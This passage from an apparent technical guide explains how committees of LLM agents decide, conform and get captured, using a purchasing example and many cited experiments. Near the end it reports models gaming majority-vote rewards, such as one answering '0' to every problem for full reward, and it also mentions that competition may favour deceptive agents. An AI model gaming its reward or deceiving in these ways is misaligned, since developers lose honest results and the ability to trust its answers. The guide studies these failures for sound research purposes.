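| Quality | Birch | Alder | 55% |
| Delivery | Birch | Birch | 95% |
| Contract | Alder | Alder | 60% |
| Finance | Alder | Birch | 90% |

The finance member switched to Birch after reading about the late shipments, while the cost and quality members switched to Alder after a long argument about price. Five common rules then give these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict | Works well if |
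|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | Birch, 3 to 2 | Members are usually right, err separately and have little to tell one another |
| Vote on final answers | Alder, 3 to 2 | Discussion corrects more answers than it spoils |
| Consensus | None | Members give way only for good reasons, and the company can wait |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Birch, 185 to 175 | More confident members are more often right |
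| Contract member as chair | Alder | The chair is more accurate than a vote |

The confidence-weighted vote adds up the stated percentages, so Alder would have won if the delivery member had written 80% instead of 95%. If the percentages were accurate and the members' errors independent, multiplying the odds would be better, which gives (19 × 9)/(1.5 × 1.22 × 1.5), or about 62 to 1 for Birch. But these members have just read one another's arguments, so their errors are not independent and 62 to 1 is too high.

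Consensus is the most demanding rule. Five independent members who are each right 70% of the time would agree unanimously only 17% of the time, but when they did, they would be right 98.6% of the time. Discussion makes agreement more common but weaker as evidence, because some members may agree only because the others do.

### Voting and consensus on different kinds of question

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules in groups of three Llama 3 agents. Under the three consensus rules, discussion ended once more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. The first two rules are effectively the same for three agents, since two out of three satisfies both. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then each cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them, or approved as many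 as they liked.

Approval voting worked badly because the agents approved so many answers that 59% of discussions on one test still had no winner after five rounds. The table leaves out approval voting and gives average scores for the other voting rules and consensus.

| Questions | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B | One 70B agent reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
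| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a passage) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning questions. With the smaller model, consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge questions, and voting led by 13.2 points on reasoning questions. Results with the larger model support this advice much less. The leads shrink to 0.7 and 4.4 points, and the second comes almost entirely from SQuAD. The large gap on MuSR disappears because it arose when the smaller model failed to follow the prompts under consensus.

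The SQuAD gap is real, but it comes from the questions that have no answer in the passage. With the smaller model, consensus did better on those questions and voting did better on the rest, which suggests that consensus groups were more likely to conclude that there was no answer. A purchasing committee that is allowed to answer "neither supplier" could show the same tendency.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the amount of discussion. Groups under consensus rules stopped after 1.4 rounds on average, and on MMLU about 80% of those that needed two agreeing agents stopped in the first round. Because the agents spoke in turn, consensus often meant little more than another agent endorsing the first draft. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. In the voting groups, limiting discussion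 to seeing one another's solutions from the previous round raised it by 7.4 points. These gains are as large as most of the differences between voting and consensus, so private first answers probably matter more than the choice between the two.

### Giving some votes more weight

If members choose between two equally likely options, their errors are independent, and the developer knows how accurate each member is, the best weight for a member's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. A member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85.

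Developers often lack such records and use the members' stated confidence instead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighting almost never changed the answer, and when it did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time. In each test, the votes were repeated answers from a single model. Confidence might be more useful when the members are different models, although it may also be harder to compare between them.

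Another method gives more weight to members whose reasoning differs from the others'. In the experiment by Patel with three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, the members read extracts from one another's explanations and answered again. Each member's vote then had a weight proportional to

1 − (its average cosine similarity to the other members).

On 100 school mathematics problems this scored 87%, compared with 84% for self-consistency, which takes the majority among five separate answers from one model.

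A hundred questions are too few to establish that difference. In the most favourable case, the methods differed on only three questions and the new one got all three right. If the methods were equally accurate, all three differences would favour the same method a quarter of the time. If each method had its own random sample of questions, reliably detecting a three-point gap would take about 2,200 questions per method. When Patel reran the experiment on the same problems, both methods scored 85%.

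The formula also shows that the weights could hardly have mattered. Suppose two of the three members agree, the cosine between their explanations is c, and the third member's average cosine to them is s. The third member's weight is 1 − s and the pair's combined weight is 2 − c − s, so the pair leads by 1 − c. Since c cannot exceed 1, the weights can never overturn a two-to-one majority in a committee of three, and they decide the result only if all three answers differ. Making the embeddings orthogonal first makes all the weights equal, which reduces the method to an ordinary vote after an exchange of extracts.

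### Deciding when to overturn a majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the disagreements in which the minority is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions privately and then debated them for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of those, or about one in four.

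The researchers described each debate with 22 measurements, such as whether the lone member kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often others endorsed its reasoning. They trained a small statistical model, not a language model, to estimate the chance that the lone member was right. The program overturned the majority only when this estimate exceeded a threshold.

| Who decides the split cases | Helpful overturns | Harmful overturns | Change in accuracy |
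|---|---|---|---|
| The minority, always | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| The statistical model | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The gain of 1.7 points is probably an overestimate. He et al. chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets, using the same predictions on which they measured the gain, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. A single threshold for all six sets, also chosen after seeing the results, gave a gain of 1.1 points.

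GPT-4o's result may not be as bad as it looks, because the overturns counted as harmful appear to include every case in which the minority was wrong, even if the majority was wrong too. Replacing one wrong answer with another does no damage, so if this happened in 24 of GPT-4o's 94 cases, its loss would disappear.

The method needs hundreds of past disagreements with known answers, which few purchasing departments have. An easier way to use the idea is to send some split decisions to a person, especially if the lone dissenter has cited a fact that the other members did not address.

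### Panels that agree on a score

Some committees return a score instead of choosing an option. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) compared single judges with pairs of agents, one assigned a strict role and the other a lenient one, that discussed their scores and tried to agree. The two tasks asked for subjective marks under a written rubric. On both, a single judge's scores and rankings were closer to those of humans.

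The opposing roles seem to be the main cause. The strict prompt alone pulled scores well below the human ones. Pairs that discussed their scores without opposing roles matched the human scores better than pairs with opposing roles. Hiding the agents' scores from each other widened the gap between those scores but did not bring the result closer to the human ones.

The biases of opposing roles cancel out only if they are equally large. Suppose people would give a supplier's proposal 7 out of 10. If a strict judge gives it 2 and a lenient one gives it 8, a compromise of 5 is further from people's score than the lenient judge's 8.

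### What a chair adds to a decision

A chair can ignore the vote count and decide on the evidence, but its own habits then affect every decision. Bai and colleagues' simulated surgical department discussed each of its 20 cases three times under each persona, which shows how consistent the chair's decisions were.

| Chair's persona | Operate now | All three rulings agree | Agreement expected by chance |
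|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column gives the agreement expected if each chair ruled at random with its own overall frequencies. If the autocratic chair ruled at random to operate in 93.3% of runs, its three rulings would match about 0.933³ + 0.067³, or 81%, of the time. The autocratic and avoidant chairs' agreement was only about four points above chance, compared with 25 points for the chair without a persona. The two chairs were therefore more consistent mainly because they gave almost every patient the same ruling.

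One case shows how an autocratic chair can be consistent and still miss a problem. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his records pointed both to a compressed spinal cord and to excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, surgeons performed that operation first, but the man's walking kept getting worse and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

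Bai and colleagues did not grade the rulings, and "bias" here means a shift away from the chair without a persona, so the experiment does not show which chair made the best decisions. Still, a developer who reruns a committee to check its reliability should compare the agreement between runs with the agreement expected by chance.

### How chairs use what members tell them

A chair might also just count the members' opinions, in which case it adds little to a vote. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* with eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave a senior agent prepared material to read and changed one feature of it at a time.

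In the first test, agents decided whether a conference should accept a paper. They could read the whole paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three vague reviews opposed the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it. The agents sided with the vague majority 48% of the time overall, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Some of this was the agents' own judgement, since they disagreed with the conference on 31% of papers when they read the paper alone. The reviews therefore added about 17 percentage points on average, but nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, agents sided with two vague reviewers against one detailed reviewer 28% of the time. This rose to 53% with three vague reviewers and 62% with four.

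Having a second agent make the final decision provided almost no protection. The first agent wrote a recommendation, and the second, which had access to the same material, agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases.

Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In simulated court cases, one side's argument contained a false statement about the history of the case, and the judge repeated it as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. The cases were real ones from the US Supreme Court, so the judges may have remembered some of them.

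The agents did worse at passing on qualifications. In simulated parliamentary reports, agents citing a witness's claim left out both of the limitations the witness had stated, such as a small sample, 47% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain, because three human annotators' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. In the purchasing committee, the equivalent mistake would be for the chair to report Alder's price as €4.10 without mentioning the freight charge.

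Telling the agents about their duties, such as deciding independently of the count, reduced how often they followed the vague majority from 48% to 28%, and how often they dropped both limitations from 47% to 33%. But it also reduced how often they followed a majority of detailed reviews, from 99% to 91%, even though that majority agreed with the conference's real decision. Xie and colleagues did not compare senior agents with committees that had no chair, so their results show weaknesses of chairs but not that a vote would do better.

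### Managers with limited powers and elected leaders

A chair's authority can also cover the work that comes before a decision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared two kinds of team, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. In flat teams the manager passed the work along and could comment on it. In hierarchical teams the manager could also order an agent to redo its part, up to twice in a run. The other agents' prompts were the same in both kinds of team.

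Flat teams wrote better reports, according to Bai and colleagues. The agents wrote in stages, each building on the last one's work, so the result is only indirect evidence about a chair that chooses between answers. It is still a reason to test whether a manager's corrections improve the work before adopting that structure.

Members could also elect their leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents drew on a shared resource they could exhaust. Groups that voted on whose policy to follow had better welfare and survival than groups with fixed leaders or no leader. They mostly elected agents that aimed to maximise the whole group's reward.

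Choosing someone who will not take too much is a different task from choosing someone who judges suppliers well. Members of a purchasing committee already share a goal, but they might elect whichever member argues most persuasively. A developer who has records of past decisions can instead appoint the member who has been most accurate.

### Appointing a member to disagree

All of these rules can fail if the members agree too early, so some developers add an agent whose job is to dissent. In 2025, Wang, Yan and colleagues introduced one called the Catfish Agent for committees that make clinical decisions. Bai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents in medical committees agree too early unless one of them dissents.

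A scripted dissenter also argues against right answers, which is the main objection to using one. When the nine judges in Kohli's panel were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, or about once for every ten times they were right. A dissenter that always opposed them would therefore break even only if it were about ten times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Even when lone members in the debates of He and colleagues had reached their own answers without being told to disagree, they were right only a quarter of the time. In hidden-profile tasks, one dissenter helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash.

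General instructions to be critical have not helped much either. In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, such instructions raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 1.1 points, a gain too small to rely on. Agents asked to challenge a finished answer objected to 75% of the wrong answers that another model had supplied, so they could often recognise a mistake. But when they challenged their own group's answers and proposed replacements, the results were no better overall and slightly worse on the reasoning questions.

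It is probably safer to have the dissenter raise objections without giving it a vote or asking it for another answer. In the surgical department, the program gave the chair a separate list of the most serious warnings. The autocratic chair acted on 76% of those but left 72% of all warnings unaddressed. The seriousness of the listed warnings must explain part of the difference, but a list at least makes unanswered objections easy to see.

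In the purchasing committee, the dissenter could be required to quote a line from the files for each objection. If the others had settled on Alder, the dissenter could cite the freight note and the late shipments. If they had settled on Birch, the strongest objection in the files might be a single faulty batch, which the members could consider without changing their answer.

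## Testing a committee for conformity and capture

A dissenter or a cap on message length can help one committee and hurt another, so developers have to measure how discussion changes the answers of the committee they plan to use. They need questions with known answers, such as past purchasing decisions, and a controlling program that can replay a discussion with one thing changed.

### The test procedure

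1. Ask every member each question privately, and save its answer and reasons.
2. Run the discussion and save every prompt in full, which records whose messages each member received, in what order and under what headings.
3. Save each member's final answer and the joint answer.
4. Go back to the saved first answers and have each member reconsider alone. It gets its own first answer and the same instructions as in the discussion, but nothing from the others.
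5. Go back again and repeat the discussion with one member's message replaced, or with that member removed. Do this for each member in turn.
6. Repeat some discussions with nothing changed, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose five members answer 200 questions, which gives 1,000 first answers, and 700 of these are right.

| | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Right answers afterwards | Gain |
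|---|---|---|---|---|
| After discussion | 60 | 90 | 730 | 3.0 points |
| After reconsidering alone | 25 | 40 | 715 | 1.5 points |
| Difference | 35 | 50 | 15 | 1.5 points |

Half of the 3-point gain comes from answering twice, so a developer who compared only the first and last answers would wrongly credit all of it to discussion. After the effect of answering twice is subtracted, discussion accounts for 35 of the 60 harmful flips.

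The net figure doesn't show how many right answers discussion spoiled and how many it protected. If 15 of the harmful flips occurred in both versions, then members gave up 45 right answers only in discussion and 10 only when alone, so discussion spoiled 45 answers and protected 10. To find these numbers, the developer has to compare the two versions answer by answer.

The gain in this comparison is uncertain. If 25 of the helpful flips also occurred in both versions, 75 answers were right only after discussion and 60 were right only after reconsidering alone. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for discussion's contribution would run from about −0.8 to 3.8 points. The interval should probably be wider, because five members answering the same question tend to make the same mistakes. Two hundred questions are enough to detect serious harm but too few to confirm a gain of 1.5 points.

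### Separating conformity from instability

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 academic questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of them, which left 5,200 individual answers to follow. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions.

| What the copy saw besides its own first answer | Share of answers that changed |
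|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.98% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.85% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

The first row measures instability, the tendency to change an answer on a second look without new information. Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another copy's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. In a third category, with 487 cases, the copy kept its answer under both conditions and switched only after reading the others' reasoning.

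The paper's two main percentages are correct but have different denominators. When copies reconsidered alone, they changed 1,923 of the 5,200 answers (37%). Of the 3,277 answers they kept, 960 (29%) met the definition of strict conformity. Those 960 are 18.5% of all 5,200 answers.

Of the 960 conforming changes, 295 were harmful flips, 349 were helpful flips and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. An earlier version of the paper said 63.6% of conforming changes went from right to wrong. That percentage matches the harmful flips and the wrong-to-wrong changes added together (611 of 960), and is more than double the actual share of harmful flips (30.7%).

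The average also hides how often a lone right member gives up its answer. Among copies that were right and would have kept their answer on their own, those with no peer in agreement switched to a peer's wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing only the answers and 96% after reading the reasoning. When three of the four peers agreed with the copy, both rates were about 6%. A developer should therefore report flips separately for members with no support, some support and majority support.

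Individual gains may not improve the joint answer. On the disputed questions, copies were right 45.9% of the time after reading one another's reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and reading one another's reasoning used 57% more tokens.

One weakness of the definition of strict conformity is that it relies on a single rerun without peers. A copy might keep its answer by chance in that rerun, then switch by chance to a peer's answer in the run with peers, and it would be counted as conforming. Running the version without peers twice would show how often this happens.

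The wording of the instruction also affects how often answers change. In a separate test on expert science questions, copies changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also varies by model. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, both without seeing any peers. The Asch-style rates for one model are therefore little guide to another's unless they are reported with this no-peer baseline.

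A low conformity rate is not a sensible target either. Hao and colleagues selected the 20% of cases in which a copy was most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and used a prompt that encouraged independence. Both harmful and helpful changes of answer became less common, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

### Signs of groupthink in the whole exchange

Flip counts measure each member separately. *GILCID* proposes five quantitative measures for groups, which cover groupthink and three phenomena that psychologists associate with it: group polarization, the spiral of silence and pressure to conform. It finds that the type of task, group size and authority within the group affect the results, so a developer should test the committee on its real task and with its real chair.

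Group polarization means discussion moves opinions further in the direction the group already favoured. If members rate Alder on a scale from −2 to 2, a rise in the average from 0.5 to 1.2 after discussion would be polarization. This can be reasonable, since members who learn of a new point in Alder's favour should rate it higher.

In a spiral of silence, people who believe they are in the minority say less, which makes their view look rarer than it is. To detect this, the program would have to ask each member for another private answer after the discussion and compare it with what the member posted, because the transcript alone can't show it. The program could then identify, for example, a delivery member that privately prefers Birch but writes only about Alder's strengths.

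Conformity and polarization need separate measures because they can move in opposite directions. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents discussed a question until they agreed. Some agents' prompts had an extra line, such as one saying they preferred not to hold the group up. This pressure to conform reduced polarization by 0.23 points on the opinion scale, perhaps because agents that give way to one another settle nearer the middle. A committee could therefore show little polarization and still have a serious conformity problem.

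### Measuring influence and balance

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measures that need no right answers. The one closest to capture is influence asymmetry. A member earns credit each time another member adopts the answer it gave in the previous round. The credit is larger if a judge model rates the adopting member's reasoning highly. If pₐ is member a's share of all the credit and there are A members, then

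asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ pₐ ln pₐ) / ln A.

The result is 0 if all members have equal influence and 1 if one member has all of it.

Suppose the cost and contract members choose Alder, and the other three then switch to Alder with equally good reasoning. The cost and contract members each get half of the credit, so the asymmetry is 1 − ln 2/ln 5, or 0.57. The result would be the same if the cost member wrote the argument that persuaded everyone and the contract member wrote only that it agreed, because the measure records who held an answer first and not what caused the others to adopt it.

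The second measure, balance, is meant to detect agreement that comes too suddenly. It tracks the spread of opinions from round to round:

balance = (1 − largest drop in one round / total drop) × (1 − V/(T − 2)).

T is the number of rounds, including the first answers, and V is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the total drop to avoid dividing by zero. The balance is 0.75 if the spread falls in four equal steps over five rounds, and 0 if it falls all at once.

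Balance scores can be misleading. A committee whose members never change their minds scores a perfect 1, because the spread never drops, while one that agrees at once because someone posts the freight note scores 0. The formula also needs at least three rounds, so it doesn't work for a committee that revises its answers only once.

Pitre and colleagues caused obvious failures on purpose with GPT-4o to check that the measures detect them. When they prompted one agent to dominate, the evenness of influence (1 minus the asymmetry) fell by 83% and balance by 29%. When they prompted the agents to agree early, balance fell by 76% and evenness by 24%.

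On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, evenness of influence had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55 with getting the right answer, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for reaching consensus. But the experiment gave agents complementary roles, such as sceptic and verifier. In other committees, the most influential member's influence may be justified, so highly uneven influence is only a reason to investigate. The developer can do this by replaying the discussion with that member's message changed.

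### Whether different answers reflect a change of mind

Varied arguments may make a committee look safe from groupthink. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested whether groups that produce more varied text are also more willing to correct an error. Five copies of one model discussed a false claim that the prompt presented as settled, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer. After four turns, the program inserted an authoritative correction. A group counted as recovered if its replies contained words from the correction and a judge model found that the group had accepted it.

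In some runs, when the agents' replies became unusually similar, the program also told them that they were agreeing too quickly and that each had to name a flaw or blind spot in the consensus. Arman measured similarity by converting the replies into embeddings and calculating how tightly they clustered.

| Model | Recovery in ordinary discussion | Recovery with the instruction to dissent | Tagged replies after the instruction that kept the false claim |
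|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.9% | 61.6% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.1% | 26.1% | 94% |

Both models' replies became more varied after the instruction, but only GPT-4o mini recovered more often. Gemini's agents mostly offered new explanations supporting the same false claim. A developer who looked only at the variety of the text would have thought the instruction worked on both models.

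The last column is less certain than the others because it comes from 160 replies in one set of runs, and GPT-4o mini tagged them, including its own. Some of the increase in variety might have occurred without the instruction, since the program intervened just after similarity had peaked. That would not explain the difference in recovery, because instructions given at random times also helped GPT-4o mini but not Gemini.

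The test can also reward a committee for believing anything labelled as authoritative, because the correction is an authoritative statement. To catch this, a developer could mix in false corrections of true claims and check that the committee rejects them. The coffee-machine maker might tell half of its test committees that Alder's freight charge applies and the other half that it doesn't, with the quotation available for all of them to check.

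### Swapping one member to distinguish capture from deserved influence

A swap can show what the committee would have decided if a member had written something else, which measures taken from a transcript cannot. The program keeps the other members' first answers fixed, replaces one member's message, and lets the discussion continue from there.

The developer has to test both right and wrong messages to tell capture from deserved influence. Suppose two committees each decide 80 of 100 past questions correctly when the cost member's message is blank. The program then inserts a right message from the cost member in one run and a wrong one of similar length in another.

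| Cost member's message | Right decisions, first committee | Right decisions, second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 80 | 80 |
| Right | 92 | 92 |
| Wrong | 76 | 45 |

In each committee, a right message from the cost member corrects 12 of the 20 wrong decisions (60%). A wrong message turns 4 of the 80 right decisions wrong in the first committee (5%) and 35 in the second (44%). The cost member has earned its influence on the first committee, which follows it mainly when it is right, but has captured the second, which follows it almost as readily when it is wrong.

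A captured committee can still benefit from the member that controls it. If the cost member is right with probability p, its messages change the second committee's score by 12p − 35(1 − p) points on average, which is a gain if p is above 74%. The first committee gains if p is above 25%. A cost member that is right 90% of the time would help both, but in the second committee a single misread quotation could easily decide the purchase.

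This calculation assumes that inserted mistakes are as persuasive as natural ones. The best wrong messages to insert are those the member wrote in earlier runs when it made the mistake unprompted. A member told to argue for a wrong answer, as in most persuasion experiments, may write a more polished case than it would if it had made the mistake itself.

Different swaps can show where the influence comes from. If the program puts the cost member's text under the quality member's name and the others still follow it, the text is persuasive. If they follow whatever appears under the cost member's name, the influence comes from the title or position. The program can also replace the delivery member's recommendation while leaving its delivery record in place. If the others still choose Birch, they are following that record.

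Removing a member altogether is harder to interpret, because it takes away the member's private facts as well as its opinion, and a committee of four can tie. Putting those facts on a shared board and a neutral message in the member's place avoids both problems.

Replacing one member at a time can miss two members that capture a committee together. If the cost and contract members both argue for Alder, the committee may still choose Alder when only one of them is replaced, so neither will seem to affect the choice. Replacing pairs of members would reveal this, and a committee of five has only ten pairs.

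The company needs to repeat all of these tests when it changes a model. In *Who Flips?*, seven models abandoned right answers at rates from 17.5% to 97.3% when given a coherent argument for a wrong option, so a replacement may be much easier to sway than its predecessor.

### Testing when no right answer is known

Swapping the supplier a member argues for can reveal capture even if nobody knows which supplier is better. The program has the cost member argue for Alder in one run and for Birch in another, with arguments of similar length and quality, then does the same for every other member. If the committee picks whichever supplier the cost member argues for, but does not do so for any other member, the cost member is deciding the outcome, though the test does not show whether that influence is justified.

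The developer can also change a fact and see how the verdict moves, since the developer often knows which way it should move without knowing what it should be. Raising Alder's freight charge from €0.60 to €1.60 should not make the committee more favourable to Alder. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of Alder's packaging, should make no difference. If the verdict changes more when the packaging detail is added than when the freight charge is raised, something is wrong with the discussion.

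People can also judge the discussion itself. Pitre and colleagues showed annotators pairs of debates on city planning and politics and asked which had the better deliberation. In 65% to 76% of pairs, most annotators preferred the debate with more evenly spread influence, while in 51% to 57% most preferred the one that reached consensus. However, the instructions told annotators to consider fairness of influence, which accounts for some of this agreement, and a fair discussion can still end in a bad decision.

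In purchasing, the answer often becomes known later. The coffee-machine maker can save the members' private first answers and the joint recommendation, then compare them with the chosen supplier's deliveries and invoices over the following year. The comparison will be incomplete because the company never sees how the rejected supplier would have performed, but the company can still find out which members predicted the late shipments and extra charges.

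## Rewarding, keeping and replacing members

The coffee-machine maker can use a record of which members predicted the late shipments to decide which ones to keep. Without that record, it may judge members by something easier to see, such as how often the committee adopted their recommendations. Over many purchases, this could make the committee worse by keeping members that are persuasive but often wrong.

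### How a winning style spreads

Suppose the company has a large pool of members with two styles of prompt. Cautious members are right 75% of the time and assertive members 60%, but assertive members prevail in discussion with weight 0.6 and cautious ones with weight 0.4. After each round of purchases, the company refills the pool by copying prompts in proportion to those weights. If x is the share of assertive members, the next share is

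x′ = 0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)).

If 20% of members are assertive at the start, 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27.3%, are assertive after the first round. Each round multiplies the odds that a member is assertive by 1.5. If the company instead copies members in proportion to correctness, the weights are 0.60 for assertive members and 0.75 for the others, and each round multiplies the odds by 0.8.

| Rounds | Assertive share, copying winners | Average accuracy | Assertive share, copying by correctness | Average accuracy |
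|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% | 72.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 70.9% | 16.7% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 65.2% | 7.6% | 73.9% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 61.0% | 2.6% | 74.6% |

Scoring members on both winning and accuracy can also fail. Suppose winning counts for a share w of a member's score and accuracy for the rest, and that assertive members always score 0.6 while cautious members score 0.75 − 0.35w. Assertive members then score higher, and so spread, whenever winning counts for more than about 43% of the score.

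The calculation leaves out chance, which matters in a small committee. Suppose the company's committee has five members, one of them assertive, and the company repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen member's prompt with a copy of another's. If it picks the prompt to copy by the winning weights, the assertive prompt eventually fills all five places 38% of the time. If it picks by correctness, this still happens 12% of the time.

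The example also keeps the weights fixed, introduces no new prompts and assumes that winning is unrelated to being right on a particular question. It tracks the accuracy of individual members, not of the committee. The committee's accuracy can fall if copying members based on correctness leaves it with similar members that make the same mistakes.

### Where selection comes from

Hammond and colleagues compare training one model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, users and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to natural selection. Ideas can also spread through selection. A developer can copy a successful prompt from one agent to another in seconds, without retraining either, so selection among agents can work much faster than in biology.

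They also think it plausible that competition favours traits such as deception and aggression, particularly when developers choose systems by how well they perform relative to others. A committee that keeps the members with the most wins also selects on relative performance, even though its members are supposed to share a goal.

Selection also occurs when agents can choose their partners, which Hammond and colleagues discuss under network effects. An agent might prefer partners that respond quickly, cost little, work well with its own software or resemble it. Popular agents could then become more central than anyone intended. If members of the purchasing committee could decide whom to consult, the committee might turn into a star network with a quick and confident cost member at its hub.

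In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which each could gain by not cooperating, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. According to a summary by Hammond and colleagues, groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often stayed below 60%. The same selection procedure can therefore affect models differently, though the game had no right or wrong answers.

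More recent experiments have shown selection in the training of models and in the copying of prompts. There is much less evidence on partner choice in committees, and the idea that a committee could get worse over months of replacements, as in the invented example, is still an extrapolation.

### Training members to agree

Developers sometimes train a model on its own majority answers so that nobody has to supply the correct ones. The model answers a question many times, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) rewards every answer that matches the most common one. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common, and the next vote favours it even more strongly. The paper reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty.

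Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that collecting more votes makes the majority more stable but cannot correct one that is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority answer from 25 attempts is right only 15% of the time.

Training a model on majority answers can raise its average accuracy while removing correct dissent on the questions where the majority is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on seven questions in ten and 20% of the time on the other three, which averages 62%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But on the three hard questions, the chance that at least one of five independent copies is right falls from 67% to zero.

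Models can also learn to agree on answers that have nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave "0" as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed on 0. In a less extreme case, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that majority rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with itself much faster than training on known answers did, without a matching gain in accuracy on competition mathematics.

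The most direct test on committees had better results. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model debate for two rounds, then trained the model to favour the majority's answers or reasoning. The best of four training methods raised the committee's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) from 49.6% to 63.1% with a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, about twice the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

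Rewarding models for matching correct answers was not clearly better than rewarding them for matching majority answers. When Samanta and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model each way, its committee scored 84.2% on GSM8K with majority answers and 83.2% with correct ones. On a harder mathematics set, the scores were 44.8% and 48.6%. Part of the benefit of training came from answers that finished within a tight limit of 256 tokens, but the models also improved when tested without the limit.

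Rewarding single answers for matching the majority of first answers, with no debate, lowered the same Llama model's individual accuracy on GSM8K by 13.5 points. Training it instead to prefer the majority's reasoning over the minority's raised accuracy by 12.9 points without debate and 18.2 points with it.

These results are compatible if majority answers are usually right at first but the model later has nothing more to learn from them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes training runs that improve and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled under what conditions training without known answers works. A developer who tries it should measure accuracy on separate questions throughout, since agreement can rise whether the model is improving or collapsing.

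### Training members to persuade

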